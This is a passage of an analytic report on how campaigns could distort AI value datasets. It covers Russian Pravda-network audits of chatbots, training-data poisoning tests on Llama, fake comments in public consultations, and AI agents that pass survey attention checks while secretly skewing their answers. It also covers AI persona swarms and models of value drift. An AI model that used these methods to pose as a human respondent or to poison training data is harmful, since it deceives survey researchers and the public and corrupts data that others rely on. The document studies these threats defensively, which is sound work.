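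These figures also depend heavily on what counts as repeating a claim. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that contained it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and 34%. In most of the other cases, Claude named the Russian source and added a warning or a contradiction. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) has a similar problem of definition, since its 24% failure rate for May 2025 includes cases where the chatbot failed to respond.

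Chatbots now do fairly well at challenging false stories when the questions concern prominent news. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, conducted with NewsGuard, of six chatbots on 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did.

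| Audit | Systems | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 chatbots | False stories spread by Pravda | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 chatbots | Ten narrow claims and three broad ones | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 chatbots | Recent false stories from three states | About 75% debunked the claim |
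| GDI, October 2026 | 2 models | Claims without mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim, 20–34% as fact |

None of these percentages measures how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda. That depends on how often they ask about villages like Volnoye, and only the companies have the records to calculate it.

### Live search is not training

In the last three audits, the chatbots could search the web. A chatbot that repeats a Pravda article it has just found has not been captured, and it may answer differently tomorrow if the search results change. Reports on the network have often confused live search with training. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote of the "retrieved data" of chatbots, but Meduza's headline was *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The 33% figure has since been used to argue for filtering training corpora,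 for example in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages.

To find out what a model has learned, an auditor has to switch off its web search or use a model that never had it. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, took the second approach in April 2026 for *Pravda in the pipeline*. It first counted the pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl's archive. There were 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

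The growth is striking, but the total is still small. 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of the about 2 billion in a single monthly release of Common Crawl. Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million documents with official Chinese wording in one corpus, nearly 80 times as many. Common Crawl is also only an archive, which developers filter before training.

DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model without post-training, had learned propaganda from its training data. The data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the lab used an older article from the Russian state broadcaster RT. The article, published in January 2023, was about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. When the lab gave the model the first sentence, the model reproduced the article almost word for word.

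It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation called Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages. But a model can learn from a page without being able to reproduce it, so this result doesn't prove the pages were missing from the training data.

A Chinese operation called Glassbridge failed because its websites load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archive holds empty pages. Press releases on the same sites loaded without the script, and the model could reproduce one about a Chinese state documentary on the Iraq war. Whether propaganda enters a corpus can therefore depend as much on web design as on the amount of propaganda.

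This evidence does not establish DFRLab's claims that the result of successful poisoning is permanent and that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models. DFRLab relies partly on the finding that 250 documents can teach a model a response to a rare trigger, but the biolabs story competes with articles that debunk it. A model can also reproduce an article without answering that its claims are true, and DFRLab did not ask the model whether the laboratories exist. Models can learn corrections from training data too. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that including fact-checking articles in that data may greatly improve a model's answers about false stories.

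### From political answers to moral values

The Pravda audits concern facts, such as who holds a village, and provide almost no evidence about moral values. The Chinese results are more relevant to values, because praise for a government is a judgment. But the judges in those studies chose the answer that made the country look better. An answer can do that by leaving out a scandal, even if what the model treats as right or wrong has not changed.

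The effect also seems narrow. If the models had learned from Chinese text that citizens should defer to authority, their Chinese answers should have been more favourable to governments in general, but they were not more favourable to the British or American government. Several models favoured Russia and North Korea more in Chinese, which could equally reflect a wider tolerance of authoritarian rule or friendly coverage of those two countries in the Chinese press. China's new textbooks had a similarly narrow effect on students.

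A better test would be to describe an invented country that jails its critics and ask models in several languages whether this is wrong. If the answers differed by language, the models would have learned a moral position, not just an attitude toward one government. None of these audits included such a question.

The favourable answers count as capture only if they misrepresent Chinese speakers, which is also unclear because researchers disagree about how many Chinese citizens hide their opposition to the Communist Party. If few do, the answers may reflect public opinion fairly well, but if many do, a model trained on what they publish will learn the opinions they pretend to have. *TildeOpen LLM* makes this point about Russian text on state-controlled subjects, where the apparent agreement comes from the legal suppression of other views.

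Even so, the work of Waight and colleagues is the best evidence that an organisation can change the judgments of commercial models without access to the companies that build them. The organisation need not be a government, as a smaller study by the team, covering vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, found signs that public health authorities influence models in a similar way. The team expects the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases consistently, and works in a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country.

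An egg producers' association that publishes in English would struggle to meet these conditions, because people who disagree with the association have written a vast amount of English text about animals. It would be more likely to meet them in a small country where it writes most of the published text about hens.

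## Documented cases of faked participation in consultations and surveys

A campaign that can't write most of the text on a subject can instead invent participants in consultations and surveys. These are convenient targets because they count people, so every invented person adds a vote. The best-documented cases involve governments and pollsters, but AI developers who ask people about their values face the same problem.

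### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. New York Attorney General Letitia James investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports where the fake comments came from.

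| Who produced the fake comments | Position on the rules | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies working for a broadband industry campaign | Against | Over 8.5 million |
| A 19-year-old in California | For | Over 7.7 million |
| Unknown, many with postal addresses outside the US | For | Over 1.6 million |

Although the numbers of fake comments on the two sides were similar, they could still make opinion look more divided than it was. Early in the consultation, Pressman (2017) reported in *Turns Out Almost All Non-Spam Net Neutrality Comments Support Rules* that a single comment opposing the rules had arrived 440,000 times, while nearly all the non-spam comments supported them. Suppose that 90% of the final total of about 4 million genuine comments supported the rules. Adding the fakes would lower that figure to 59%.

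The industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. According to internal documents, it wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The campaign used marketing firms that collect people's contact details. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* describes how most of the comments were supposed to come from people who signed up while claiming an offer, such as a discounted children's film. But the firms made up the sign-ups. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew this, so a sponsor can apparently end up with millions of fabricated participants without asking for any.

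Identical comments were the easiest fakes to find, but Jeff Kao used language-processing software that could also group comments that made the same point in different words (Fortune, November 2017).

The names on the comments gave investigators stronger evidence. One advertising company claimed that its ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but none of those people had agreed to do so. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, the company copied about 1.4 million of the names from records stolen in a data breach, and most of the others from a list it had supplied for an earlier FCC consultation. Another comment carried the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. An AI developer could look for reused text and names in a public dataset, but it could not demand a campaign's internal documents.

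Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million. They had also worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns, which produced over a million comments to federal agencies, though those comments were not necessarily fake. The FCC repealed the rules, as its chairman had intended from the start, so the fake comments may not have changed the decision.

### Bots on vaping and letters about gas heaters

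Fake responses came closer to reversing the result of a British consultation on smoking and vaping in October 2023. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) summarises Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore's research on the consultation. The health department excluded 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent. If it had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the 27,921 responses it accepted, 79.6% supported restrictions. The ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

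These fakes were crude. Nearly all of them answered the same three questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). The department said that such responses often arrived in rapid succession from a few internet addresses, with combinations of answers that the form would not have let a genuine respondent give. None contained free text, so there is no evidence that a language model wrote them, although the Guardian called them AI bots. Maani and Gilmore could not identify the sender. They also could not check the classification, because the department withheld the technical data behind it.

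Maani told the Guardian that "what we can't catch, we don't know about". Careful campaigns are less likely to be discovered, so the known cases probably make campaigns look clumsier than they are.

A large organised response can also be genuine. In an earlier British consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. A real person who signs a campaign's letter may fully agree with it. A developer that discarded every organised response would lose sincere opinions along with fabricated ones.

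In a later case, in June 2025, the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against new fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for writing individual advocacy letters. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the authority's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the emails. It is still unclear whether the participants were fake and how much of the text AI wrote.

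With only five replies, the true share of people who would disown their emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if those who replied were typical. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted over half a million people. If so, a 4% response rate would account for all the emails without any invented senders. The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced it, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, and almost 40 local governments opposed the fees. In March 2026, 22 elected officials asked California prosecutors to investigate this campaign and a similar one, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

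Identical wording exposed the 440,000 comments in 2017. Individually worded letters lack that clue, so the authority had to ask the senders themselves, and most did not answer.

### Whether AI agents already answer surveys

Developers who want the public's views usually pay a survey company to recruit people, which keeps out anyone who merely finds the web page. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI agent could pass as one of those recruits. He gave an OpenAI model an invented age, education, income and home state, and told it to answer consistently with them. The agent took 20 attention checks, which survey companies use to catch careless respondents and bots, 300 times each, and passed 99.8% of the 6,000 trials. When Westwood gave it tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting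 the US Constitution, it nearly always declined.

The agent could also push a result in a chosen direction. When instructed to favour the Republicans, the agent increased its support for their 2028 presidential candidate from 38% to 97%, while the party allegiance it reported stayed about the same. Checking the sample's mix of Democrats and Republicans would therefore not have revealed the manipulation.

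Westwood then calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 election. The numbers are small because the race was close. A candidate who leads by one point in a poll of 1,600 people has 16 more supporters than the rival, so 17 fake responses favoring the rival would reverse the order, whether people or machines submitted them. Pushing the false lead beyond the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake respondents.

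Westwood did not alter any real poll. He acknowledges that an attacker would also need accounts with a survey company and would depend on the company selecting them. Polls that contact people at randomly chosen addresses or phone numbers are probably immune.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood conflates three things: people who ask a chatbot to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that join a survey panel and maintain an account there by themselves. His experiment showed only that an agent can complete a survey. The agent never had to get past the checks that panel companies run on their members' devices and behaviour over many surveys. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that he withheld his code, so nobody can replicate the test, though publishing it would have made fraud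 easier.

The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected this reply. One of its authors works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the question. But the distinction they draw is sound, and it matters for capture because a campaign needs many accounts that last for months, and passing attention checks overcomes only one of the obstacles.

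Two attempts to measure how many AI agents already answer surveys produced conflicting results. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a Prolific-funded study by Andrew Gordon and colleagues, covered 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. Their detector flagged 11–16% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and at most 1% everywhere else. Even the flagged responses looked like the work of scripted bots. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on almost every measure.

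The detector had earlier identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Ordinary commercial chatbots completed 100 of the 125 and Prolific's own agent completed the rest, so it is unclear how the detector would perform against an agent that someone outside Prolific built to evade it. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, objects that outsiders cannot test the detector.

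*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher rates. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people who took them in person. Some who failed may have been people who copied answers from a chatbot or paid less attention than they would have in a laboratory. The two studies also used different tests and may have covered different platforms. Agents are probably rare on the best panels, but nobody has a reliable figure for the rest.

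The direction of fake answers matters as much as their number. Suppose that real people in a survey split 60–40 on whether the suffering of hens should count in farm policy, and that every fake respondent sides with the minority. If fakes make up 1% of the sample, the recorded result is 59–41. At 16%, it is almost even, and at 41%, it is 35–65. But most people who cheat on surveys want the payment and don't care about the result. If the fakes answered at random, the result at 16% would still be 58–42. Neither study tested whether the suspect respondents favored the same side, so neither provides evidence of a campaign.

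Real people who answer with chatbots may be a bigger problem at present. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a laboratory that found obvious signs of chatbot use in up to 45% of submissions. Some participants submitted answers saying that they don't experience confusion the way humans do. If people answer moral questions this way, a developer who surveys the public's values will partly collect the values of existing chatbots, even without a campaign.

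Inventing a whole survey is easier still. The journalist Neal Rothschild (2026) reports in *Synthetic everything is warping America* that a polling firm confessed in August 2026 to faking results in two prominent US races. In October, another firm, Wedgewood Polls, admitted that it had no real data behind most of its polls. By then, several poll aggregators, including the New York Times, had used its numbers, and AI services had drawn on them in answers about 15 races, according to *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026). The polls were at most a few months old, so the services probably found them through live search rather than learning them in training. Wedgewood made its admission after one aggregator examined its raw data and asked about it. A developer could make the same check before relying on published surveys.

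### AI personas that imitate a community

Unlike a lone survey respondent, a group of fake people can also talk to one another and to real users. In *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues warned about "swarms" of AI personas. According to the Max Planck Society's summary, *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, each persona would have a lasting identity and remember earlier conversations. With little human supervision, the personas would pursue a shared goal on several platforms, varying their tone and content and adjusting to how people respond.

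Schroeder and colleagues worry less about false claims than about synthetic consensus, the illusion that everyone agrees. It could affect a value dataset through the personas' posts and through the posts of real people who copy the apparent agreement or hide their doubts. As with planted votes, deleting the personas later would not remove the posts they influenced.

None of the documented cases was such a swarm. The vaping bots wrote no text, the suspect responses on Mechanical Turk resembled older scripts, and the California emails were single messages, not conversations. Researchers have separately demonstrated some of the abilities a swarm would need. Westwood's agent kept up a consistent identity throughout a survey, and other chatbots have changed people's political views. These results don't show that anyone could run hundreds of personas for months without being discovered. But a successful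 swarm would be hard to notice, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exists.

### How exposed developers' own consultations are

AI developers have mostly consulted small groups that they recruited themselves. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 exercise in which Anthropic and its partners consulted about 1,000 Americans. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on each other's. The team turned statements with broad support into principles.

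Recruitment protects such an exercise from a flood like the one at the FCC, because a campaign would first have to get its accounts into the recruited sample. Votes on individual statements are easier to manipulate. Suppose 1,000 participants write 1,000 statements and each votes on 40 of them, so the average statement gets only 40 votes. If the vote on a principle about hens is 24–16 in favour, nine coordinated accounts could reverse the result, provided the platform showed them the statement.

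OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project surveyed people, but OpenAI itself decided which rules to change. To influence those rules, a campaign would have had to shift the survey results toward a change that OpenAI was willing to adopt. The same discretion lets a company set aside views that the public sincerely holds.

OpenAI also takes public feedback on the Model Spec. If anyone can submit it, the process is more like the FCC's consultation than a recruited panel is, though a developer can judge comments by their reasons instead of counting them. The attacks described here affected governments, polls and research panels, not a developer's consultation. This is limited reassurance, because the public would learn of such an attack only if the developer noticed and disclosed it, or if the attacker confessed.

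Even real participants may repeat a campaign's words instead of stating their own values. Edelman and colleagues argue that free-text answers are often full of political slogans such as "Family Values" or "Abolish the Police". A slogan may be shorthand for a considered view about child welfare or public safety, or it may only signal which side the writer is on. A model trained on the text cannot reliably distinguish the two. If the egg producers popularised the phrase "farmers first", some participants who repeated it might care about rural jobs, while others might simply dislike animal activists. The staff member or language model interpreting the phrase would then largely decide what principle it became.

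Edelman and colleagues prefer a method called moral graph elicitation, in which a chatbot interviews participants about a particular case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot asks what participants would pay attention to in choosing a response, such as whether it is kind or supportive, rather than which side they are on. Participants who disagree about abortion may still agree on some of these considerations.

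Some of the paper's authors also developed this method, but one of the paper's own objections applies to it. After a long conversation with a chatbot, it is hard to distinguish what people wanted to say from suggestions they merely accepted. An interview also might not expose a fabricated participant, since Westwood's agent gave reasons for its opinions in spelling and vocabulary that matched the education it claimed to have.

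## Telling moral change from manipulation over time

If a developer collects people's moral views only once, the dataset will become outdated when those views change. Collecting them repeatedly keeps the dataset current, but also adds any changes of opinion that a campaign has caused. To avoid both problems, the developer has to decide which changes a model should learn.

### How wrong a frozen dataset becomes

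The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, has asked since 1973 whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. In 2002, 33% of those who gave an opinion chose "not wrong at all" and 55% chose "always wrong". By 2022, the figures were 61% and 29%. A dataset frozen in 2002 would therefore have been 28 points off after 20 years, and it would have had the majority on the wrong side. One frozen in 1990 would have been almost 30 points off by 2010, but one frozen in 1973 only 11 points off by 1993. (These are raw counts, without the weights that correct for who responds.)

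Opinion can also reverse. In Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), 62% of Americans call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, down from 71% in 2022. A frozen dataset would have done no harm on other questions. According to Gallup, American views on wearing animal fur have hardly changed since 2001, and about six in ten find it acceptable.

A developer could compromise by updating gradually. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a simple rule for how a personal assistant tracks its user's values, and it would work for a dataset too:

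new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × current opinion

If opinion moves steadily by v points a year and each new survey gets a weight of λ, the estimate ends up v/λ points behind. Between 2002 and 2022, the share answering "not wrong at all" rose by about 1.4 points a year. A developer's estimate would have trailed by 14 points if each new survey had a weight of 10%, and by about 3 if the weight were 50%.

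Now suppose a campaign shifts reported opinion by 10 points for one year. The estimate moves by 1 point with a weight of 10% and by 5 points with a weight of 50%. Slow updating therefore protects against short campaigns, but it also delays the response to genuine change. It protects much less against long campaigns. If the campaign lasts ten years, the estimate moves by 6.5 points even with a weight of 10%.

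Some changes in the data come from people answering inconsistently rather than from moral change or manipulation. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose between hypothetical kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and included the same six cases repeatedly. People changed their answers to a repeated case about 6–20% of the time, most often on the harder ones. A developer who re-interviews raters should expect that much change even if no campaign has reached them.

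Some participants also relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired or worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore the first kind of change and learn from the second, but Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone which had occurred.

### Three tests of a legitimate change

The movements to abolish slavery and to legalise same-sex marriage are good hard cases because both had organisers and both succeeded. Almost everyone now endorses abolition, but people still dispute same-sex marriage. American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022. Over 12 years, court rulings and state laws brought it to most states before the Supreme Court extended it to the whole country in 2015, as Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) recount in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*.

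One test is whether people would endorse the change on reflection. Asking them afterwards isn't enough, since anyone who has been persuaded, honestly or not, will tend to say yes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a more demanding standard as a goal for a future superintelligent AI. In his starting example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then look for the wishes that these improved versions of people share.

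Yudkowsky wanted the method to allow for moral growth, such as the abolition of slavery. Many people once thought slavery was normal and harmless, and he hoped the extrapolation would show which present practices will later horrify us in the same way.

Same-sex marriage is harder to judge. Someone who opposed it in 1996 because they mistakenly believed that children fare worse with two mothers might change their mind on learning the facts. Someone who opposed it on religious grounds might not, and the outcome could depend on whether "growing wiser" means spending years in a church or in a philosophy department. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread" and wants the AI to leave such questions open.

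He also warns against humans extrapolating for one another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer. A developer who has only surveys and interviews is in the same position as Fred's friends, and could correct a factual mistake but not much more.

Another test is whether the campaigners brought about the change without lies or threats, and whether their opponents could answer. Same-sex marriage does fairly well. Its opponents have kept arguing, voting and litigating, and in their current or most recent sessions, lawmakers in at least 11 states introduced bills calling for a ban. China's politics textbooks do badly, because students could not choose other ones. But American abolition took a civil war, so a strict version of the test would reject a change that almost everyone endorses. The test also favours the older view unless people apply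 it to that view too. For example, the laws that upheld slavery gave enslaved people no say.

A developer could instead check whether a new view survives exposure to counterarguments. Support for same-sex marriage grew for two decades despite public opposition, which counts in its favour. Among Republicans, however, Gallup found that support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes. This drop could mean that the earlier support was shallow or that the later pressure was manipulative.

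Whether a view survives counterarguments is also a less reliable sign of manipulation than it seems. Antisemitism instilled by Nazi schools was still measurable after half a century of counterarguments, and a reasonable view might not survive a conversation with a skilled AI persuader.

### Whether the tests smuggle in a moral view

All three tests contain terms that somebody has to interpret. Edelman and colleagues make this objection to theories that correct people's preferences for missing information, because the preferences themselves don't determine what "full information" includes. For example, a charity that films injured hens would call the footage a relevant fact that most shoppers have never faced, while egg producers would call it emotional manipulation. Whoever decides whether an informed person must have watched the film also largely decides what the test's answer about hens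 will be.

Edelman and colleagues reply that a developer can take a position on the structure of values without dictating their content. For example, a new value may count as an improvement if the person who holds it sees it as repairing an error or omission in the old one. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect, and use it to decide when each should give way. On this view, abolition looks like the consistent application of a general principle of human dignity rather than a random change of taste. This test excludes some changes, such as those that come from fear, but it doesn't exclude clever rationalisations. A person who stops caring about hens can also claim to have corrected the error of sentimentality.

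Yudkowsky's answer is to let people's extrapolated wishes determine how the extrapolation should work. He concedes that the programmers still choose where the process starts, and that different starting points may lead to different results. A critique, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a puzzle about a mathematical game. Learning can change what people want as well as how they pursue it, so what they learn first matters a great deal.

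The objection is correct, especially in partisan disputes, but the developer has no neutral alternative, because learning from every change and learning from none are also moral positions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the normative problem of choosing a target from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and the dynamic problem of a target that moves. Better surveys help only with the last two. On the normative problem, a developer can state its judgment openly and prefer rules that both sides of a dispute would accept before knowing whom they favour. Both sides are more likely to agree in advance to a ban on lies and threats than to a ruling on the film.

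### Whose preferences count, and when

The choice is more pressing when an AI can influence the preferences it serves. To study this, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modified a standard mathematical model of decision-making so that how a person scores the AI's actions can change over time (*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*).

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them, so he scores the first at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. The total reaches +100 after three steps and keeps rising. If doing nothing scores 0, an AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him, while an AI that goes by his original preferences will show him none.

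Freezing preferences at the start can also go wrong. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to recover. Retraining on his current views may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him miserable.

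Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each has a flaw.

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI converts Bob, then pleases the new Bob |
| Those the person has at the end | The AI converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| Those the person had at the start | A conspiracy theorist can never recover |
| Those the person would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that path, and may still push Derek into poetry |
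| Those at each moment, with all influence forbidden | In most of the examples, the AI does nothing |
| Those of the present moment, with no thought for later | The AI offers clickbait, which pleases now and costs trust later |
| One set that somebody has judged to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgment |
| All the preferences the person could have, each of which must favour the AI's plan over inaction | For Bob, the AI does nothing |

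Using a frozen value dataset resembles optimizing for people's starting preferences, while using a constantly updated one is closer to optimizing for their current or final preferences. Carroll and colleagues place coherent extrapolated volition among the objectives that depend on one correct set of preferences.

They also point out that the numbers in Bob's case could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, where the influence seems welcome instead. No formula that uses only the scores can separate the two cases, which is the smuggling objection in mathematical form. The examples are small and built to expose flaws, so they don't show how often real systems would go wrong. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

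### When models learn from people who learn from models

Chatbots influence people's opinions, and developers train the next chatbots on what people write and prefer. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modelled this loop for a question with a true answer. Each user gathers private evidence, tells the chatbot their opinion, and receives a summary of everyone's opinions. The user then treats the summary as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion. The chatbot learns the strengthened opinion and includes it in the next summary.

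Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the model gives to each user, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the model. If

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the group never settles on the truth, however much evidence comes in. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. For millions of users the condition looks almost impossible to avoid, but the weight on each user should shrink as their number grows. If the model simply averaged its users, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the group would go wrong only if λ₂ exceeded 1, meaning that users trusted the model more than themselves.

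Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played members of the public and another copy played an authority that summed up their opinions. On all four topics, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. The researchers had told the copies how far to trust the authority, and no new facts entered the discussion, so some convergence was to be expected.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed 837,989 conversations that people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. When people wrote about morality, politics and religion, the variety of ideas in their messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the heaviest users, the estimated effect of new versions was negative on all six measures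 but statistically significant on only two. They call this early evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. People may also write about fewer subjects without agreeing more about them.

Tomašev and colleagues studied a different loop, in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns its user's values and pulls the user back toward them. Their model also contains an outside "environment", a set of values that suits current conditions and drifts over time. The user ends up behind it by

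(α + λ) / (λ × w) steps of drift

where α is the assistant's pull on the user, λ is how fast the assistant updates, and w is how fast people adapt by themselves. With the paper's standard settings (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the user trails by 40 steps, compared with 20 without an assistant. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag to 24. In simulations of a sudden large change, users with a strong assistant stayed stuck and kept using it, because the assistant still agreed with them.

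Tomašev and colleagues conclude from this that assistants should adapt faster. This assumes that it is right to follow the environment. But if a campaign is moving the environment, the same equations imply that an assistant that is slow to adapt protects its user, and faster updating removes that protection.

A feedback loop between models and users matters to a campaign mainly because it amplifies the campaign's effect. Suppose a campaign shifts a model by 10 points and then stops. If users adopt a fifth of that shift and the next model learns half of the change in users, the next model is off by 1 point and the one after that by 0.1, so the shift dies out. It would last much longer if people passed on more of what chatbots tell them, as survey respondents do when they paste in a chatbot's answer as their own.

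### Signs of an organised shift

Without access to people's reasons, a developer might look for statistical traces of organisation, most obviously speed, but a fast change isn't necessarily manipulated. American views of same-sex relations changed quickly after a long standstill, with no sign that the change was fake. *Americans move dramatically toward acceptance of homosexuality* (2011), a University of Chicago release, reports that the share calling such relations "always wrong" was 70% in 1973 and 75% in 1987, then fell to 54% by 2000.

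Single-year changes are even harder to interpret. Arnold (2026) reports in *Gallup poll* that acceptance of having children outside marriage fell by nine points in 2026, of birth control by seven and of gambling by six. Each Gallup survey has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the difference between two has a margin of about 5.7. All three drops exceed that margin, though the drop for gambling does so only slightly. But the survey covers about 20 subjects, so chance alone would push roughly one of them past the margin every year. An alarm based on speed would also never detect a campaign that shifted opinion slowly.

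Shared wording exposed the crudest fake comments on net neutrality. But sincere movements share slogans too, and most of the web pages that repeat official Chinese phrases don't belong to the government. People who draft their comments with the same chatbot may also sound alike, even if they have never heard of one another. And a campaign can use a chatbot to word every message differently.

A developer could also check whether a change is concentrated in certain groups, since a campaign may reach some people and miss others. The recent fall in support for same-sex marriage would look suspicious by this test, because it was concentrated among Republicans. Support fell by six points among independents, a third of the Republican drop, and stayed at 87% among Democrats. But reforms also often start in one group, and a campaign that controls national broadcasting or schools can move every group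 at once.

Support within a group can also change because its membership changes. If 55 of 100 Republicans support same-sex marriage and 20 of the supporters leave the party, support among those who remain drops to 44% without anyone changing their mind. Changes in membership can't be the whole explanation here, because support also fell in the population as a whole.

If organised deception is rare, even a fairly good sign of it would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose deception causes 5 of every 100 shifts in opinion, and the sign appears in 80% of those shifts and 20% of the others. It would flag 4 deceptive shifts and 19 honest ones. A developer who discarded all 23 would protect a model's values on 4 questions but keep them out of date on 19.

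## Which safeguards protect value datasets, and what they cost

Developers can make it harder for a campaign to succeed even if they can't recognise it by its statistical traces. Safeguards exist at every stage, from recruiting raters to testing the finished model. Most work against fake participants, fewer against insincere reports, and hardly any against persuasion.

### Choosing the people who answer

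A campaign that can easily send its supporters to an open website will struggle to get them into a random sample. Suppose a developer draws 500 people from an official register of 10 million adults and checks their identities. Invented people are not on the register. A group of 2,000 real people, all of whom might misreport their views, has only about a 10% chance of getting even one member into the sample.

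Low response rates weaken this protection. Suppose the developer invites 10,000 people and the normal response rate is 5%. If a movement includes 2% of the population and gets all its invited members to reply, it would supply 200 of the 690 answers, or 29%. Following up with people who don't reply is slow and expensive. Random samples also tend to be small, so they suit a survey about principles better than collecting the many thousands of comparisons needed to train a reward model.

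Identity checks can also frighten people, and Marcus warns in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that forcing users to hand over identity cards would endanger whistleblowers and dissidents. He prefers credentials that prove someone is a unique human without revealing who they are.

### Proof of personhood

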